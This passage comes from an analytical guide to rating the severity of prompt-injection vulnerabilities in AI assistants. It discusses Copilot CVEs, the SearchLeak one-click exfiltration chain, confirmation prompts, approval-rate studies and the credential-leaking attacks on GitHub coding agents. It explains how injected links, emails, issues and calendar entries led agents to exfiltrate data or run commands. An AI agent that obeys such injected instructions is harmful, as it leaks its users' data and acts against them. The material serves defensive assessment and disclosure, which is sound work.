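| CVE-2026-24299 | March 2026 | Required | 5.3 | Critical | No | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-26133 | March 2026 | Required | 7.1 | Important | Yes | GCVE |
| CVE-2026-26136 | March 2026 | Required | 6.5 | Critical | No | GCVE |
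| CVE-2026-26129 | May 2026 | None | 7.5 | Critical | Yes | MSRC |
| CVE-2026-26164 | May 2026 | None | 7.5 | Critical | Yes | MSRC |
| CVE-2026-41090 | May 2026 | Required | 9.3 | Critical | No | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-42827 | May 2026 | Required | 6.5 | Critical | No | GCVE, STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | Required | 6.5 | Critical | No | Microsoft |
| CVE-2026-42895 | June 2026 | Required | 6.5 | Critical | No | MSRC |
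| CVE-2026-48561 | July 2026 | Required | 9.6 | Critical | No | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-24301 (CoSnitch) | August 2026 | Required | 8.8 | Critical | No | MSRC |

The rule matches the published rating for five of the thirteen flaws. All four that needed no interaction are Critical, as the rule requires. The rule would rate the other nine Important because they needed interaction, but only one has that rating and eight are Critical. Guessing Critical every time would have been right for twelve of the thirteen.

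The CVSS score doesn't predict the tier any better. Five of the flaws rated Critical have Medium CVSS scores, and the only flaw rated Important has a High one.

The table omits two other Copilot vulnerabilities because they aren't injections. MSRC's *CVE-2026-41106 Microsoft 365 Copilot Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* describes a flaw that redirects people from a Microsoft address to an outside site. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) describes a missing login check. Both are rated Critical, but only the redirect flaw needs user interaction.

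### Why the sample is skewed

These records aren't a random sample of the reports Microsoft receives. Cloud companies traditionally published nothing about a flaw in their own services unless customers had to act. In MSRC's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for "critical cloud service vulnerabilities" even if customers had nothing to install, but it made no such promise for less serious ones.

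Copilot runs mainly on Microsoft's servers, so if a researcher reports a one-click attack and Microsoft rates it Important, the company can fix it without publishing a CVE. The cases in which Microsoft followed its rule for clicks are therefore most likely to be missing from the published CVEs, and we can't use the eight exceptions in thirteen to estimate how often Microsoft departs from the rule.

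But the skew doesn't explain the exceptions, because the published rule puts attacks that need a click in the lower tier regardless of which flaws Microsoft chooses to publish.

The table is also incomplete. stack.watch's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* counts 14 vulnerabilities for 2026 under that product name, including an authorisation flaw from November, and notes that others may appear under different names. vuln.today's *365 copilot* describes a command injection from September that needs a logged-in account but no action by anyone else. This flaw would fit the rule if Microsoft rated it Critical, but the page doesn't give a tier.

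### SearchLeak

SearchLeak is the best-documented exception. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, gives the account of Varonis, the company that found it. The attack was on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through an employee's mail, calendar and files. The employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot did the rest. Three boundaries failed in turn:

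1. Copilot treated text that the attacker had put in the link as the employee's own request, and searched the employee's data.
2. Copilot's answer included an image address carrying the stolen data. A safeguard should have made it harmless, but the safeguard ran only once the answer was complete, and the employee's browser had already requested the image.
3. The page accepted images only from approved sources. One of them was another Microsoft service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

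Taler writes that the attack needed all three failures. The second and third are familiar web flaws, so a conventional fix for either would have stopped this attack, even if the model still followed the instructions in the link.

The attacker could reach whatever the employee could, including files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Sign-in codes and password-reset links were probably the most dangerous things to lose, because they could give the attacker access to other accounts. The published demonstration extracted only the subject line of an email. Taler infers the wider losses from what Copilot could search, which is reasonable because the same search covered the other material.

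According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and found no evidence of malicious use.

#### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis had already used the same first step against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack it called Reprompt. This is the one-click attack that could continue after the victim closed the chat. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the step also worked on the enterprise product, which is supposed to have stronger safeguards.

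A third one-click attack followed in August 2026. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* identifies it as CVE-2026-24301, and MSRC credits a Varonis researcher among its finders. Microsoft rated it Critical, the same rating it gave SearchLeak. It is well established that both attacks require a click, so a mistaken user interaction value can't explain the Critical ratings.

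### Why SearchLeak has two scores

Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5, but some databases give 7.5. The two vectors differ only in user interaction, which is Required in the 6.5 score and None in the 7.5 score. User interaction makes the same one-point difference in NVD's version of the EchoLeak score.

Reports conflict over who gave the higher score. The Next Web rejected another outlet's statement that it came from NVD, because NVD's entry showed 6.5. The history of the entry explains the confusion:

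| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Microsoft publishes the CVE with interaction Required and a score of 6.5 |
| 5 June | NVD's entry contains only Microsoft's score, and NVD is still analysing the flaw |
| 8 June | NVD adds its own vector, with interaction None, which gives 7.5 |
| 15 June | News sites begin describing the one-click attack |

The first event comes from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), the second from CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-42824* (2026), and the last two from CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). Microsoft's record has only one version, dated 4 June, so the 7.5 score didn't come from a Microsoft correction. NVD's entry lists both scores, but The Next Web seems to have noticed only Microsoft's.

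NVD doesn't explain its choice. The dates suggest that its analyst had little information, because Microsoft's description doesn't mention a link and the news reports that did came out a week later. But the analyst did have Microsoft's vector, and still changed Required to None. Now that Taler has described the attack, Required is clearly the right value.

GCVE shows that NVD made the same change to CVE-2026-42827. The correct value is harder to establish for that flaw because there is no published account of the attack. Using NVD's values instead of Microsoft's for both flaws would change the count from five agreements and eight exceptions to seven agreements and six exceptions. An assessor who doesn't check whose vector a database uses could therefore conclude that Microsoft follows its rule more often than it does.

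#### Databases that mix the two

Strobes' *CVE-2026-42824* gives only the 7.5 score and doesn't say who assigned it. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42824* gives the 6.5 score but describes the flaw as missing authentication, whereas Microsoft calls it command injection. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* combines Microsoft's Critical tier with NVD's user interaction value, and this combination makes SearchLeak look like a perfect example of the rule.

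A temporal score can reveal a mixture like this. With the temporal values Microsoft chose for both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, a base score of 7.5 gives a temporal score of 6.5. STAR Labs shows a temporal score of 5.7, which corresponds to a base score of 6.5, so its page evidently shows NVD's base score beside Microsoft's temporal score.

The same check casts doubt on the only apparent exception in the other direction, what seems to be a zero-click flaw that Microsoft rated too low. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42893* covers this Copilot flaw in Outlook for iOS, which could let an attacker tamper with data. It lists the flaw as needing no user interaction, with a base score of 7.5 and an Important rating. It also lists a temporal score of 6.4, but a base score of 7.5 would give 6.5.

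A base score of 7.4 would give 6.4. CVSS produces a 7.4 for a High loss of integrity if interaction is Required and Scope is Changed. Those may well be Microsoft's values, in which case the Important rating fits the rule. But a few other combinations would also give 6.4, so it is safer not to count this flaw as either an agreement or an exception.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) has the opposite problem. It rates the flaw Critical, with no user interaction and a base score of 7.5, but its temporal score of 8.1 fits only a base score of 9.3. It also lists integrity as High in one place and None in another. A network attack with High confidentiality and integrity losses and a Changed scope scores 9.3 if it needs user interaction and 10.0 if it doesn't. This was probably a ninth exception, but only Microsoft's own vector could confirm it.

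### The attack that Microsoft rated Important

CVE-2026-26133 is the only flaw in the table that needed user interaction and received the lower tier. Permiso's attack used it to put a false security notice in Copilot's summary of an email.

The attack could take more than the email's contents. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports that Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and put them in the attacker's link. GCVE's copy of Microsoft's record lists a High loss of confidentiality, as for SearchLeak, but also a Low loss of integrity. The integrity loss gives this flaw a higher CVSS score than SearchLeak, 7.1 against 6.5, even though its tier is lower.

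Several differences could justify the lower tier. SearchLeak's victim only had to open a link, and the rest was automatic. Permiso's victim had to request a summary, believe the notice and then click. Permiso's attack also worked unevenly. It was most likely to work in Copilot in Teams. Outlook's Summarise button sometimes refused to process the email, and the attack was usually even less likely to work in Outlook's chat pane.

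The repair also differed. Customers had to update the 20 affected apps, including Outlook, Teams and Word on phones, but they didn't have to do anything for SearchLeak. Microsoft doesn't say whether any of these differences affected the tier.

### Possible reasons for the exceptions

Microsoft hasn't publicly explained any of the eight exceptions in its records. Some possible explanations draw on its published policies, but applying those policies to a particular flaw is inference.

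#### Ease of exploitation

Microsoft says its severity ratings can take ease of exploitation into account. This could explain SearchLeak's rating, because a link to a genuine Microsoft address is easy to send and hard to recognise as an attack. It could also explain why Permiso's less reliable attack received a lower tier.

CVE-2026-24299 is strong evidence that ease of exploitation doesn't generally explain why click-required attacks are rated Critical. The flaw is rated Critical even though Microsoft scored it as needing user interaction and having High attack complexity. It is the only flaw in the table with High attack complexity, and its CVSS score of 5.3 is the lowest of the thirteen.

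#### Sensitivity of the data

Microsoft says in its criteria for online services that it considers how sensitive the exposed data is. A mailbox can contain passwords, medical details and unpublished accounts, so it would be understandable if Microsoft put the theft of one in a higher tier.

But Permiso's attack also reached private workplace messages, and it was rated Important. Microsoft rated CVE-2026-42895 Critical even though MSRC records no loss of confidentiality for it. That flaw let an attacker tamper with data after some interaction. The sensitivity of the data may have contributed to some of the ratings, but it doesn't distinguish the Critical flaws from the Important one.

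#### A different scale

Microsoft may not have used the AI bug bar for these ratings. The MSRC files link each tier to the company's general Security Update Severity Rating System. The link appears in the same form in every file, so it may be boilerplate and only weak evidence of how an assessor reached the rating.

The general system doesn't clearly make SearchLeak Critical either, because it rates the compromise of user data as Important. But it makes an allowance for unavoidable everyday use, such as browsing to a web page, and an assessor could reasonably extend that to clicking a link that opens Copilot and starts it working without asking the user. That reading would cover SearchLeak but not Permiso's attack, which depended on a notice deceiving the victim.

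The criteria for online services are another possible explanation for the eight exceptions. At least five of the eight were flaws that Microsoft repaired on its own servers, while the one Important flaw required customers to update their apps. This pattern could result from a separate, stricter practice for hosted services or from Microsoft's policy of publishing hosted flaws only when they are critical. There isn't enough information in the public records to distinguish the two.

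Action1's *CVE-2026-48561* describes an exception to the pattern, a Critical flaw that needs user interaction. But the flaw lets an attacker run code, and Microsoft's older criteria have long allowed a Critical rating for code that runs after a single click.

#### Inconsistency

Microsoft may apply its rule unevenly, or choose the tier and the CVSS vector separately without checking that they agree. Its records contain signs of loose coordination. The file for CVE-2025-59272 is titled "Information Disclosure" but lists the impact as spoofing. Microsoft added CVSS scores to it in November 2025, about six weeks after publication, and called this "an informational change only".

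CVE-2025-59252 changed more. Its score rose from 6.5 to 9.3 on 22 November 2025, when Microsoft changed user interaction from Required to None, changed the scope and added a Low loss of integrity (Genevois Informatique, *CVE-2025-59252*). On 11 December, the description changed from spoofing to information disclosure (yack.one, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). The flaw now has the same vector as EchoLeak and fits the rule. If Microsoft had already rated it Critical in October, it would have been an exception to the rule for its first six weeks.

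Other organisations' assessments can remain based on the old values after a rating changes. On 18 October, while the user interaction value was still Required, CISA decided that attackers couldn't reliably automate this attack. GCVE still shows that decision beside the new value of None.

Similar corrections could remove some of the present exceptions, but not SearchLeak and CoSnitch, because the victim did have to click. Microsoft gave both the same tier, more than two months apart, which makes a single careless rating less likely. The most plausible explanation is that Microsoft rates a link as Critical if clicking it immediately makes its hosted Copilot leak data, whatever its AI bug bar says about clicks. This is a guess based on two well-documented cases.

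### How to use these precedents

A researcher who finds a similar one-click attack on Microsoft's hosted Copilot can reasonably ask for a Critical rating and cite SearchLeak. The argument is weaker if the victim must also believe a false message, because Permiso's attack is then the closer precedent. Either way, the comparison should use Microsoft's own vector and give its date, since a database may show NVD's values or an older version.

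A company that borrows Microsoft's tiers has to decide whether to follow Microsoft's published rule or the ratings it gives actual vulnerabilities. Under the rule, the refund attack that begins with a click on a stranger's link is Important. If the company goes by SearchLeak's rating instead, the attack could be Critical, especially if the assistant issues the refund as soon as the link opens. The company should choose one approach and write it down before the next report arrives. Otherwise, two assessors could give the same attack different tiers and both cite Microsoft.

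## Judge whether a confirmation step lowers the severity

A vendor can lower the tier of a zero-click flaw by making the agent ask before it acts, even if the model is no better at resisting injected text. Adding an Approve button turns version A of the refund attack, in which the assistant pays on its own, into version D. Microsoft's tier then drops from Critical to Important, and the CVSS 3.1 score for a serious refund drops from 7.5 to 6.5.

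Neither scheme tests whether people read the prompt before they press the button, so an assessor has to judge that separately. A confirmation step deserves the lower tier if:

- it covers every route to the harmful action
- software outside the model decides when it appears
- it states the real effect of approving
- it appears rarely enough that people still read it

If one route to the action has no confirmation prompt, or the model can skip the prompt, the attack can still succeed without a click and the finding should stay Critical. If the prompt is vague or appears constantly, the attack needs a click, but requiring one may stop very few attacks.

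### Every route to the action

A confirmation step covers only the action it precedes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records, and the data may leave by another path that the company permits. SalesBleed needed more than one repair because asking before a Slack post did not stop data from leaving through an image.

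Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every attempted access at the point of use. For the refund assistant, this means putting the check in the payment system. If the check is only in the chat window, a scheduled task could pay the same refund without approval, and the finding would still be version A.

An assessor should test a vendor's claims about where a safeguard applies, which can take only a few minutes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes Watch Mode, which pauses the agent if the user looks away while it is working in a sensitive account, such as email or banking. When Simon Willison tried GitHub and an online banking site in OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, Watch Mode didn't seem to start on either, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. Two sites are a small sample.

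Users also turn confirmation prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

Under the CVSS configuration rule, User Interaction would return to None if users can turn prompts off. A vendor can fairly reply that people who turn off a safeguard have accepted the risk. It seems best to publish both the rating for the default setting and the rating with prompts off, especially if many customers turn them off.

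### What decides when to ask

Vendors use "confirmation" for two mechanisms. In one, ordinary software holds the action until the user responds. In the other, the model usually requests confirmation because it was trained to.

Google's Gemini assistant has the first kind. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes confirmations for risky operations such as deleting calendar events. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, classes them as deterministic defences, and a central policy engine controls these. Google can extend them to a new attack by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

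Google Chrome has both kinds of confirmation step. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the browser's agent must ask before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which Chrome identifies by checking each address against a fixed list. The agent also needs permission before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. But Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message, so an assessor should give that step less weight than the list check.

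OpenAI trained ChatGPT's agent to ask the user for confirmation, and in OpenAI's tests it did so before 91.0% of relevant actions. The company considers that figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent asked before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

OpenAI ran those tests to find out how the agent handles its own mistakes, so they don't show how often it still asks for confirmation after accepting an attacker's instructions. In a separate test without the product's other safeguards, the model resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out. OpenAI has since advised companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

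Users of Anthropic's browser agent can have Claude ask before each action, screen its own actions and ask only when necessary, or skip approvals altogether, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Self-screening is the default in the newer version of the side panel. Claude is barred from some actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, even if the user approves them. If the ban holds, it protects the user better than a confirmation prompt would, because nobody can approve these actions by mistake.

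The guide is less clear about the mode that skips approvals. It says that Claude doesn't pause in this mode and that nothing checks its actions, but it also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, such as entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Anyone rating a flaw in this product should try the action in each mode and record what happens.

### What the prompt shows

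People can refuse a harmful action only if the confirmation prompt describes it. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, because the name of a familiar service isn't enough. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard follows this advice. When it detects that information the assistant learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user the exact information and asks whether to send it. Google's example of a Gemini confirmation lists the three calendar events the assistant is about to delete.

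Researchers have shown that approval prompts can mislead users about what they are approving. An assessor should therefore compare the prompt with what the agent does after approval. For the refund assistant, a good prompt would show the amount, the recipient and whether the shop has a matching order. The payment system would supply all three from its own records. A prompt that only asks "Allow the assistant to continue?" wouldn't justify a lower tier.

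### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A confirmation step's effect on severity depends on how often people approve malicious requests, which can't be determined from their overall approval rate. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high overall rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If three prompts in 100 are dangerous, users approve 97% whether they refuse exactly those three or refuse three harmless ones and let every dangerous one through.

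Anthropic measured something closer to this in a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

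The study is limited because its testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. The dangerous requests were also coding commands, and a shop employee may find a payment easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic also used the results to promote an alternative to prompts. Still, the effect is large, and the fall during a session fits OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking.

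People seem to read a question about a whole task more closely than repeated requests to approve individual commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't show that they would notice an attack, because many of those who rejected a plan probably just wanted a different approach.

#### Asking less often

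One way to keep confirmation prompts rare is to approve low-risk actions automatically. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can load a web address without asking if an independent crawler has already seen it on the public web, because such an address is unlikely to contain the user's private data. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different site or warns the user.

*SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, applies the idea to every tool call. The system plans the expected steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. A call goes ahead if it matches the plan and its details come from the expected source. Otherwise, the system scores how well the call fits the user's task, from 0 to 1. It blocks the call at 0.5 or below, allows it at 0.8 or above, and asks the user if the score is in between.

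On AgentDojo, a standard set of test attacks, 0.34% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 87.63% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack. But a program answered the confirmation requests, so the results don't show whether people would have answered them well.

Anthropic went further and made an automated check the default. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. In the controlled study, the classifier blocked 937 commands (89%) and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so adding their refusals would have raised the total only to 943. People might catch more if a classifier left them only a few prompts to read, but the study didn't test that.

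The evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection is weaker. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without such a safeguard, so the models themselves resisted almost every attempt. In a harder test, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks built to fool it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

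### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to decide which agents need a confirmation step at all. An agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't run on its own and requires human approval or another reliable means of validation. The refund assistant has all three because it reads strangers' email, has access to the shop's accounts and can send money. Version A breaks the rule, and version D satisfies it by adding an employee.

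Meta describes other ways to satisfy it, using an email assistant as an example. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which keeps out the attacker's text. It could work in a test environment with no private data. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent may switch arrangements during a session, provided the attack can't complete the whole path. For instance, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

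Meta's rule identifies dangerous combinations well, but it treats human approval as roughly equal to removing one of the properties. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. An assessor shouldn't lower a rating just because the vendor follows the rule. The rating should depend on whether the vendor removed a property or relied on human approval.

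### Fixes that need no human decision

#### Narrower credentials

A company can limit what the agent is able to do with its access. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, with a separate check at the system the agent is trying to use. It also notes that companies' systems limit how much human support staff can refund, because companies expect customers to mislead staff sometimes. The shop could set the same kind of limit for its assistant, which would hold even if the model followed every injected instruction.

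Individual users can also limit what an agent can access. OpenAI suggests using Atlas logged out when a task doesn't need an account, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to sensitive accounts. Chrome's design restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, though Parker writes that Google began with a simpler version.

These limits block or delay some legitimate work. A customer who is owed more than the limit has to wait for a person, and a logged-out browser can't book with a saved account. The limits also need maintenance. Anthropic describes a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability has to be configured. OpenAI warns that employees may turn to tools their employer doesn't control if the limits are too tight.

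#### Blocked outbound requests

Data theft fails if the agent can't send anything to the attacker. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, and Google says EchoLeak's method therefore doesn't apply to it. Users lose little besides some images.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode blocks much more. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, browsing uses only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. Users also lose agent mode and deep research, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. Any apps that stay connected still pose some risk, and an injected instruction can still make an answer wrong.

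Blocking requests to unknown addresses would protect the shop's customer records but wouldn't stop the refund, because the assistant issues refunds through the shop's own payment system. An assessor has to check that the fix blocks the harm the report describes.

#### No payment tool while a stranger's text is present

The shop could also remove the payment tool from any session where the assistant has read outside mail. The assistant could still summarise a refund request, but an employee would have to enter the payment in a separate system or start a new session that doesn't contain the email. The shop would lose most of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

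Removing the payment tool also changes the rating more than any confirmation prompt could, because the assistant can no longer take the privileged action. The stranger could still distort the summary, but Microsoft assigns no severity tier to that. The tool has to be removed in software, since an instruction not to use it would still leave the model able to call it.

### Version D at two approval rates

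Suppose 100 malicious emails have each led the assistant to prepare a $1,000 refund. In one shop, busy employees approve 95% of these requests, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers late in a session. In another, the confirmation prompt shows that no order exists, and employees approve only 20%. Both rates are illustrative, and 20% is far below any approval rate in Anthropic's study.

The table compares the two with designs that need no approval, using the 89% block rate from Anthropic's study and assuming Low attack complexity throughout.

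| Design | Refunds paid | Loss | Microsoft tier | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: pays at once | 100 | $100,000 | Critical | 7.5 |
| Version D: employees approve 95% | 95 | $95,000 | Important | 6.5 |
| Version D: employees approve 20% | 20 | $20,000 | Important | 6.5 |
| Pays at once, $200 limit on each refund | 100 | $20,000 | Critical | 7.5, or 5.3 if the loss is minor |
| Pays at once unless an automated check blocks it | 11 | $11,000 | Critical | 7.5 |

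Both forms of version D have the same tier and score, although one loses nearly five times as much as the other. At 95%, the approval button saves the shop only $5,000 compared with version A but lowers the finding by a full tier, while the $200 limit saves $80,000 and leaves the tier unchanged. If a vendor replaced a 95% approval prompt with the automated check, the loss would fall by almost 90%, but the finding would rise from Important to Critical because nobody would have to click.

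Version C, which requires the user to click the stranger's link, is also in the same tier. At the medical centre's median click rate of 10%, requiring that click would stop about 90% of attacks, while an approval prompt that users accept 95% of the time would stop 5%.

An assessor should therefore record the approval rate beside the tier. To measure the rate, the vendor can plant harmless imitations of malicious requests among real ones, without telling staff which they are. It can then report how many it planted, how many of those staff approved, and how many confirmation prompts staff had already seen that day. If the rate is near 95%, the company should fix the flaw as urgently as version A, whatever the tier. If it is 20%, the lower tier is reasonable, provided that the confirmation prompt covers every route to the action and the model can't skip it.

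Even 20% gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that they approve at least one of ten malicious refunds is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The same arithmetic can help the shop. If employees approve 95% of malicious requests, the chance that they refuse at least one of ten is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

An assessor should find out what happens after someone presses Reject. If the refusal only cancels that payment, the other nine still go through. If it also alerts someone who can suspend the assistant's refunds and check the recent ones, one attentive employee can stop the rest.

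## Report, pay for and disclose the finding

A vendor can check a researcher's severity rating only if the report states whose access the attacker used and what the victim did. A recording of a hijacked agent doesn't establish either of these facts.

### What the report should contain

For version B of the refund attack, in which an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a checkable report might contain these entries:

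| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Account harmed | A test employee's account at a test shop. The researcher owns both. The attacker's text came from an outside email account with no access to the shop. |
| Action taken | The assistant paid a $20 refund to someone with no order. |
| Each victim step | The employee asked for a summary. The employee did not open the email, click a link or approve the payment. |
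| Success rate | 14 of 50 runs with one request, and 9 of 50 with five other requests |
| Product version | The version number, or the date and time of the test for a hosted service, plus the model and the safeguards that were on |

If the vendor disagrees with one entry, it can correct the rating without starting again. For example, if its logs show that the employee pressed Approve, the finding becomes version D, and the rest of the report remains valid.

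A hosted assistant may have no version number that customers can see, and the vendor can change the assistant overnight. A report can give dates instead, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the organisations that issue CVEs, list dates among the details that can identify an affected product.

Researchers should test only in accounts they own, as Nassi and colleagues did, and follow the programme's rules. This can make the worst outcome harder to prove, because they can't open a real customer's records to show that the agent would disclose them. Researchers usually solve this by filling the test account with invented records and credentials that give access to nothing important.

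The report should also explain which security boundary failed. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A vendor that never promised to prevent the behaviour may accept every fact in the report and still reject the finding.

### Aonan Guan's reports on three coding agents

The security researcher Aonan Guan ran into both problems when he reported similar attacks on AI agents to three companies. All three agents worked with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs when something happens in a code repository. Each agent read text that outsiders could write and had access to the repository's credentials. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes how the agents exposed those credentials on GitHub itself, so the attacker didn't need their own server.

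Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests (proposed code changes) for security problems. Google's Gemini CLI Action handles issues and routine coding tasks. Both started automatically when an outsider posted content, so nobody at the victim's project had to act. GitHub's Copilot agent started only after a developer assigned it the attacker's issue. The issue looked harmless to the developer because GitHub's normal view hid the attacker's instructions.

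Guan calls the Copilot attack a "partial exception" to the rule that the victim does nothing. Its user interaction value would be Required under CVSS 3.1. Under version 4.0, Passive seems the best value, because assigning issues is routine and a careful developer reading the page would have seen nothing wrong.

The other two attacks depended on how the project had set up its repository. By default, GitHub withholds credentials from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Guan notes that some projects override this. Under the CVSS configuration rule, an assessor should assume the project has done so, but fewer people were at risk than used the agents.

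BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the exact dates:

| Agent | Reported | Paid | Victim's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | $100 on 25 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 on 20 January 2026 | None |
| GitHub Copilot agent | 8 February 2026 | $500 on 4 March 2026 | Assigned the issue |

#### How the companies responded

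Guan's first report to Anthropic showed only that he could make the agent run a harmless command. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the technique could steal something more sensitive, and that Guan showed it could expose credentials. Anthropic then raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4.

Anthropic's fix blocked one command that the attack had used. The company also updated its documentation, which now warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that makes a maintainer approve each outside contributor's job before it runs. This is awkward for a security review tool, because the maintainer has to decide whether to trust a change before the tool has checked it.

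Google added warnings to the agent's system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan objected that the agent still had the same tools. He also argued that Anthropic should have allowed only the few tools its reviewer needed instead of blocking one. He believed the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with changes, though he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

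GitHub first closed the report, saying the behaviour was a known issue that posed no significant security risk and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had built a filter to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. This showed that the attack crossed a boundary GitHub had intended. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

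According to BestHub, GitHub deployed a fix on 4 March. But in the reply that Guan quotes, GitHub wrote that it was still exploring ways to restrict the exposure.

#### What the 9.4 changed

Raising the score from 9.3 to 9.4 had little visible effect because both are rated Critical. The rise was probably small because an agent that runs a stranger's commands is already close to the worst case, even if no one has used it to take a credential.

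Anthropic fixed the flaw 39 days after the report. The score may have led the company to prioritise the fix, but we have no similar report with a lower score for comparison. The score evidently didn't raise the payment much. Anthropic paid $100 for a critical flaw that needed no action from a victim, while GitHub paid $500 for one that needed a developer's help and that it didn't fully accept as a flaw. The companies run separate programmes, so the difference doesn't show how either weighs user interaction when setting payments.

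The score also didn't lead to a public warning. Lyons reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none answered questions about it. SearchLeak got a CVE, although Microsoft scored it only 6.5. People using Anthropic's tool couldn't use the 9.4 to decide how urgently to update, because they first heard of it when Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, 141 days after the fix.

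### The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026, Anthropic and the browser security company LayerX disagreed about whether Anthropic had a flaw to fix in Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect the Claude desktop application to other tools. Some extensions read from services such as Google Calendar, and some run commands on the user's computer.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that used both kinds. A calendar event contained instructions, and when the user asked Claude to check recent events and deal with them, Claude passed the instructions to the extension that runs commands. That extension carried them out with the user's full privileges. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users. It called the attack zero-click and gave it the maximum CVSS score of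 10.

#### LayerX's case

LayerX argued that no legitimate task requires Claude to pass calendar data to a program that runs commands unless the user has knowingly agreed. Claude had no fixed safeguard to prevent this. The extensions also ran without a sandbox, so an attacker who controlled one could read files, take stored passwords and change system settings.

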